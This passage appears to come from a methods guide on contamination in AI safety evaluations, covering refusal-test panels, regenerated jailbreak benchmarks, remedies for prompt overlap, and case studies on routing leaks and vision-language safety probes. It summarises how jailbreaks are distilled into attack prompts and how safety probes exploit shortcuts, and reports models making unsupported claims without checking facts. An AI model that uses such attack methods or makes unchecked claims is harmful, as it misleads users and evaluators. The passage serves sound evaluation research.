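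A group can run both panels, using the old one to compare with published scores and the new one to test whether the result holds on prompts that didn't shape the system. To interpret a difference between the two scores, the group needs to know whether the new prompts are harder. It can check this by running several reference models on both panels, ideally models with no known exposure to either.

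This check is imprecise. If a reference model refuses 80% of the requests on each of two panels of 100, the difference between its two scores has a margin of error of about ±11 points. Adding prompts would reduce that margin more than adding reference models, because models tend to fail on the same prompts. With five models whose results correlate at 0.6, the margin is still about ±9 points.

Automatically regenerating benchmarks makes it easy to produce new prompts, but controlling the prompts' difficulty remains a problem. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that applies existing jailbreaks to a list of harmful requests and uses four small models to select the most effective results. Researchers can rerun it when an old benchmark becomes too easy or enters training data. The table compares selection rules applied to the same pool of single-message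 prompts. Any two of the ten test models count as separated if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

| Selection rule | Average attack success | Original requests included | Pairs of models separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53.1% | 95% | 39 of 45 |
| Most effective prompts overall | 81.8% | 77.5% | 32 of 45 |
| Most effective for each request in turn | 73.3% | 100% | 38 of 45 |
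| One per request, then most effective overall | 80.3% | 100% | 34 of 45 |

Changing the rule for choosing prompts moved the average by up to 29 points while the models stayed the same. If one year's benchmark chose prompts at random and the next year's used the most effective ones, models would appear much less safe the second year. The benchmark with the highest success rate also separated models least well, and it omitted 45 of the 200 original requests. Even with a fixed rule, adding a new jailbreak or replacing one of the four small models could change the difficulty.

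The method keeps prompts because they worked on the four small models, so those models would score worse on the finished benchmark than on a fresh set of prompts. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by reporting results on other models, but some of these are newer or larger relatives of the original four and may share their weaknesses.

Regenerated prompts are also new only in their wording. Zhang and colleagues started with the 200 standard behaviours in HarmBench, so every prompt they generated belongs to a HarmBench family. A model trained on HarmBench requests could recognise those requests despite the new wording. To build a panel that shares no families with HarmBench, researchers would have to supply new requests and audit them before generating prompts from them.

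### Keeping a panel private

Publishing a confirmation panel lets others check it, but also lets it enter training data. If the test uses public data, a group can let others check the split without reprinting the prompts. Kadadekar's release contains code, hashes and records of the dataset versions, so anyone who downloads the datasets can reconstruct the panel. Outsiders can't reconstruct a panel if its prompts are secret.

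They also can't look for faults like those Souly and colleagues found in older prompt sets. A high refusal rate on a private panel might come from crude prompts that any model would refuse, and an unusually low one might come from harmless prompts mislabeled as harmful.

A panel can also be hard to keep secret. When evaluators test a model through a company's service, the company receives every prompt. It may promise not to keep the prompts or train on them, but the evaluators usually can't verify this, so they should record the test as a possible exposure for the company's later models, even if the panel is unpublished. The safest arrangement is for evaluators to run the model on equipment they control, which is simple for open models but requires the developer's cooperation for closed ones.

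To make a private panel easier to trust, a group can publish the file's hash when it freezes the panel and release the prompts when it retires the panel. Until then, an independent reviewer with no role in developing the system can read the prompts, repeat the audit and check a sample of the judgments.

Writing the public and private panels together also helps. If the group writes 200 families together, randomly assigns half to each panel and publishes one panel, the two should be about equally difficult. Outsiders can then read the public panel to judge the quality of the private one. If a later model does much better on the public panel, exposure is a plausible explanation. However, with 100 prompts in each panel and a refusal rate near 80%, the gap would have to exceed about 11 percentage points to stand out from chance.

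## What to do when an audit finds overlap

When an audit finds that a panel overlaps with earlier work, researchers can rescore the result on the clean subset, relabel it as exploratory, run a new confirmation panel or withdraw the claim. The choice depends mainly on what the earlier use influenced. If the overlap doesn't affect the claim, as when two training sets share prompts, researchers need only disclose it in a sentence.

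### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | When it is enough |
|---|---|
| Rescore on the clean subset | Exposure may have changed the answers to the overlapping prompts but guided no choice, and enough comparable prompts remain |
| Relabel the result as exploratory | The panel helped to shape the method or the claim, and nobody needs to rely on the result yet |
| Run a new confirmation panel | The panel helped to shape the method or the claim, and the claim is important enough to justify new prompts |
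| Withdraw the claim | The result disappears without the exposed prompts, a fresh test contradicts it, or the measurement was faulty |

Rescoring takes very little work because the group already has the answers. It suits cases where a few test prompts appear in training data, like the BeaverTails prompts in *Similar Models Learn Differently* or the eight mathematics problems that Li and colleagues excluded. If the overlap is very small, the group can count every exposed prompt as a failure, and it needs no other remedy if the claim still holds.

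Relabelling takes little work, so a group planning a new panel should relabel the old result in the meantime. Withdrawing a claim means that the evidence no longer supports it, not that it has been shown to be false.

### How a clean subset can mislead

The prompts that remain after overlapping ones are removed are seldom a random sample of the original panel. An audit is most likely to flag widely copied prompts, which may be blunter than the rest or concentrated in a few topics. The score can therefore change because the mix of prompts has changed.

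To check for this, the group with the 200-prompt file could run an unexposed reference model on both the removed and the retained prompts. Its own system refused 97 of the 100 removed prompts, which had some exposure in training or selection, and 87 of the 100 retained ones. If the reference model refused 90 and 80, the removed prompts would seem to be easier, and exposure need not explain any of the 10-point gap. If it refused 85 of each, exposure would be the more likely cause. But a panel of this size could not settle the question, because the difference between the two models' gaps has a margin of error of about ±12 points, or somewhat less if the models tend to fail on the same prompts.

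The group can also correct for a change in the mix of topics. Suppose a panel has 100 prompts about hacking and 100 about weapons, and the audit removes 80 of the hacking prompts. The system refuses 10 of the 20 remaining hacking prompts and 90 of the 100 weapons prompts. Its refusal rate on the clean subset is 100 out of 120, or 83%, but weighting the two topics equally, as in the original panel, gives 70%. The margin of error grows from about ±7 points to ±11, because half of the weighted estimate comes from only 20 prompts. This correction works only for recorded features, so the group should also read the removed prompts and describe them.

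### Choices that rescoring cannot undo

Suppose a group tries an intervention at two layers of a model on 100 prompts, and later finds that 40 of the prompts were in the training data.

| | Refusals on 40 exposed prompts | Refusals on 60 clean prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 34 | 51 (85%) | 85 |
| Layer 20 | 40 | 48 (80%) | 88 |

The group chose layer 20 because it had the higher total. Rescoring lowers that layer's refusal rate from 88% to 80%, which is probably closer to the truth, but the group would not have chosen layer 20 without the exposed prompts. If it switches to layer 12 and reports 85%, it is using the same 60 clean prompts to choose the layer and to report its score. The group needs to choose again using prompts without exposure, then test the chosen layer on other unexposed prompts.

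Overlap can also affect thresholds. If a probe gives unusually high scores to harmful prompts it saw in training, a threshold set on those prompts may be too high for new ones. Deleting the prompts from the test does not change the threshold.

A hypothesis is even harder to separate from the prompts that suggested it. The remaining prompts can test it fairly only if their results didn't help form it, and a researcher who has studied the whole panel can rarely show this. The researcher also chooses how to define the clean subset, and could try several matching rules and report the one that leaves the best score.

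### Repeated prompts in a routing study

A router saves money by sending each request to either a strong, expensive model or a weak, cheap one. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, asked whether a log of these decisions could reveal sensitive topics to someone who never sees the requests. Part of the study used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Chen explored 251,230 requests from two of its files and held out 502,477 from four others.

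Chen set the router's threshold so that half of all non-sensitive requests went to the strong model. The main measure compared the share of harassment requests that went to the strong model with the share for non-sensitive requests of similar length. Before obtaining the held-out data, Chen fixed a criterion for one router, RouteLLM. The share had to be at least 10 percentage points lower for both harassment and self-harm requests, with a 97.5% confidence interval that excluded zero.

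Both results met the criterion. Chen then found that 76% of the 7,140 held-out harassment rows had prompts that occurred more than once, and that 61% repeated a prompt from the exploration files. RouteLLM scores the same text the same way each time, so these rows were almost bound to reproduce the earlier finding. The gap was 32.7 points in the exploration files and 31.6 in the held-out files.

Chen recalculated the gaps using only prompts that did not appear in the exploration files. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with 97.5% intervals for RouteLLM. The second router, notdiamond-0001, was not part of the main criterion.

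| Router and category | All held-out rows | Never-seen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, harassment | −31.6 (−32.5 to −30.7) | −19.3 (−21.6 to −16.9) |
| RouteLLM, self-harm | −23.8 (−28.9 to −19.0) | −18.6 (−25.8 to −11.6) |
| notdiamond-0001, harassment | −27.6 | −16.6 |
| notdiamond-0001, self-harm | −9.7 | −2.8 |

RouteLLM's gaps shrank but still met the criterion. The second router's self-harm gap became indistinguishable from zero.

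The harassment subset has 2,750 rows and 1,786 distinct prompts. For the gap to average 31.6 points over all rows, the removed rows must have had a gap of roughly 39 points, about twice that of the retained rows. So the repeated prompts were different in kind from the rest. The larger estimate describes these logs with repeats included, while the smaller one is a better guide to new prompts. Chen reports both and treats the smaller estimates as the robust ones.

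Rescoring was a reasonable remedy because the categories, router, operating point and criterion were already fixed, and none had been chosen using the never-seen prompts. But Chen chose the subset after seeing the full results, so the new estimates are post hoc. It helps that even the weaker end of each RouteLLM interval lies beyond 10 points. The self-harm result is less certain because it rests on only 164 distinct prompts.

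The matching rule was also approximate. Chen treated two requests as the same prompt if they had the same length in tokens and the same scores from both routers to six decimal places, without comparing their text. Different texts could match by accident, and a lightly edited copy could count as unseen.

In the same paper, Chen also relabelled and withdrew results for reasons unrelated to overlap. Chen labelled all the findings on medical requests exploratory because the automated judges that identified those requests did not reach the required accuracy. Chen also withdrew a claim that routing decisions made harassment requests much easier to identify than their length alone did. The estimated gain in AUC fell from 0.18 to about 0.01 with a more flexible model of length.

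### Shared photographs in a vision-language study

Rescoring worked for Chen because the study had not fitted the router to the repeated prompts. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the classifier under test was trained partly on the repeated material. The researchers studied models that answer requests about images, and compared two ways to detect unsafe requests. One used a probe to read the model's internal state while it processed the request. The other, a safety pass, ran the model a second time with a safety prompt and applied a probe to that run.

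The first split grouped records by the text of the request. This kept identical requests together but could put the same photograph in both training and test. In MSSBench, a benchmark with 1,200 records and only 578 images, 58.5% of the records shared an image across the splits. Records with the same image had the same label, so a classifier could succeed by recognising the photograph. Even a lookup of the image file's size recovered the held-out labels with 100% accuracy.

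The researchers then split the data by image and refitted the probes. The table shows the share of unsafe test records that each method caught with one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, at a target of false alarms on 5% of safe records.

| Benchmark and split | Probe | Safety pass |
|---|---|---|
| MSSBench, by request text | 88.0% | 76.1% |
| MSSBench, by image | 29.9% | 55.8% |
| VSCBench, by request text | 51.6% | 60.2% |
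| VSCBench, by image | 41.3% | 52.9% |

On MSSBench, the new split reversed the ranking of the two methods. Shared images probably account for most, but not necessarily all, of the probe's 58-point fall. On VSCBench, where only 2% of records shared an image across splits, the probe still fell by 10 points, perhaps because the new test set was harder. In a separate analysis that split MSSBench by the raw request text, the probe scored 84.0% instead of 88.0%, so ordinary differences between splits seem too small to explain the 58-point fall.

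Zhang and colleagues had earlier claimed that the probe was more sensitive than a safety pass. In their revision log, they marked this claim as superseded because the safety pass caught more on VSCBench under the original split. They also marked as superseded a broader claim that the probe won on every benchmark, partly because a programming error had put some records in the wrong split. When they split the data by image, the probe lost its one remaining lead over the safety pass on Qwen3-VL-8B. It still caught more than the safety pass on both benchmarks with the other model, SmolVLM2-2.2B.

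The researchers had to refit the probe and reset its threshold on a new split, because the same photographs could appear in both the data used to fit the probe and the data used to set the threshold. Removing the shared images from the old test set would not have fixed this. The new split corrected the comparison, but the panel was still not fresh, because the researchers had already seen results on the same records. Their rules treat a dataset's labels as exposed once the researchers score them.

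Shared images can also lower a score. In another test, each photograph appeared once with a harmless request and once with a harmful one. A split by request text put one of these pairings in the training set and the other in the test set, so a probe that had memorised an image's training label was wrong about that image in the test. Probes that relied on images scored between 0.11 and 0.29 AUC on Qwen3-VL-8B, far below chance.

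### Recounting old answers and collecting new ones

Rescoring uses existing answers, so it can't provide new evidence about how the model behaves. Bronder (2026) draws this distinction in *Why Didn't It Check?*, a study of models that could look up a missing fact but sometimes answered without doing so. In the main experiment, a Qwen model made 33 unsupported claims in 512 responses. A program then rebuilt all 512 cases from the stored files and reproduced every score. This replay shows that the records and the counting are consistent, but it would give the same result however unusual the prompts were.

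A behavioural replication tests whether the model makes the same mistake on new prompts with new random seeds. Bronder's rules for this kind of replication are largely the same as those for a confirmation panel, except that they require new seeds as well as new prompts.

Sending the old prompts to the model again with new seeds produces new answers, which show how much results vary by chance. In Bronder's study, 31 prompt templates produced an unsupported claim, and 29 of them did so with only one of two seeds. But a rerun can't show whether the finding extends to other prompts.

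| What the group repeats | Prompts | Answers | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of stored answers | Old | Old | Errors in records, code or counting |
| The run on the same panel | Old | New | Chance variation in the answers |
| The experiment on a new panel | New | New | Whether the finding extends beyond the first prompts |

The study also shows how relabelling a result can lead to a new panel. In a follow-up, Bronder gave the model an extra turn with no useful information in 21 cases from an earlier experiment, and none of its final answers changed. Because the cases were reused, Bronder called this result exploratory and treated it only as supporting evidence. Three later experiments tested the same point with new cases and plans fixed in advance. Uninformative replies changed none of the unsupported claims (4, 14 and 33 in the three experiments), while replies that disproved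 the claims changed all of them.

### When nobody documented a check

Some studies can neither remove overlapping prompts nor rule them out. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) trained a model to refuse to act on claims that the available evidence did not support. Correct refusals rose from 25% to 100% of 40 rated answers. The 1,063 training prompts came from the same task families as the test prompts, and Yin states that the public record includes no item-by-item check for overlap between them. The only items explicitly held out were five well-supported claims that the model was supposed to accept.

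As a control, Yin trained another copy on the same prompts with the answers shuffled. That copy refused correctly only 5% of the time, so familiarity with the prompts alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, but memorised pairs of prompts and answers still could. The trained model accepted all five held-out claims. This is weak reassurance, because a model that wrongly refused 45% of such claims would still have about a 5% chance of accepting all five.

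Yin does not claim separation beyond those five items. That is the right response when the check is missing. The result can stand as evidence about familiar kinds of task, with the overlap listed as "not checked". Searching for exact matches would take minutes with both prompt files, but outsiders can't do it because the released material supports only the summary figures.

### Keeping invalid manifests

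When an audit shows that a panel is unsuitable, the group should mark the panel's manifest as invalid instead of deleting it. The entry could read: "Panel P2, frozen 2 May, invalid from 9 June because 34 prompts match training set T1; affects result E1; replaced by panel P3." The old file and its hash should stay unchanged, and the replacement needs a new name.

The main reason to keep a faulty panel's manifest is that its prompts have already been used. If the group deletes the manifest, its next audit can't find those prompts, and someone may put them in a new panel as if they were new. The manifest also lets readers work out which published results depend on the faulty panel.

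Old results are worth keeping for a similar reason. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the programming error in their split, the corrected tables reversed a central conclusion. They could trace the reversal to the error because they had kept both sets of tables. They argue that without the old set, readers would have thought they had changed their minds.

Changes to the plan need the same treatment. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026), a study of tools for detecting machine-written Russian text, published departures from its original plan as dated amendments with reasons. Its main finding, that the tools disagreed about the effect of changing the writing task, still held after a defect in the collection of texts was corrected.

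Privacy can justify deleting a file from a repository's history. Chen removed a file containing conversation identifiers from every version of the project's repository because the study's rules did not allow the identifiers there. The paper describes the deletion, so readers know that the history changed and why.

### A model disclosure

Suppose a group reports a refusal rate and then finds that some of its test prompts were in the model's fine-tuning data. Its paper could include a paragraph like this:

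> We compared our 200-prompt refusal panel with the 3,000 fine-tuning prompts, the 60 prompts we used to choose the intervention's strength, and the surviving records of two pilots. We counted two prompts as a match if their text was identical after we standardised characters, capitals and spacing, or if a reader judged that they made the same request. The reader checked every pair in which at least half of the panel prompt's three-word runs also occurred in the other prompt. Thirty-four panel prompts matched a fine-tuning prompt, 26 exactly and 8 in different words, and all the matching training examples contained refusals. No panel prompt matched the 60 prompts used to choose the strength or the pilot records. The system refused 182 of the 200 prompts (91%, 95% confidence interval 86% to 94%) and 148 of the 166 without a match (89%, 84% to 93%). We decided to remove the matches after seeing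 the 91% result. A reference model without this fine-tuning refused 85% of both the removed and the retained prompts, but with only 34 removed prompts, this comparison could miss a difference in difficulty of about 13 points. We do not know whether the panel prompts appeared in pretraining data, whether our search missed translations or heavier rewording, or which prompts we used in the part of the second pilot whose log is missing.
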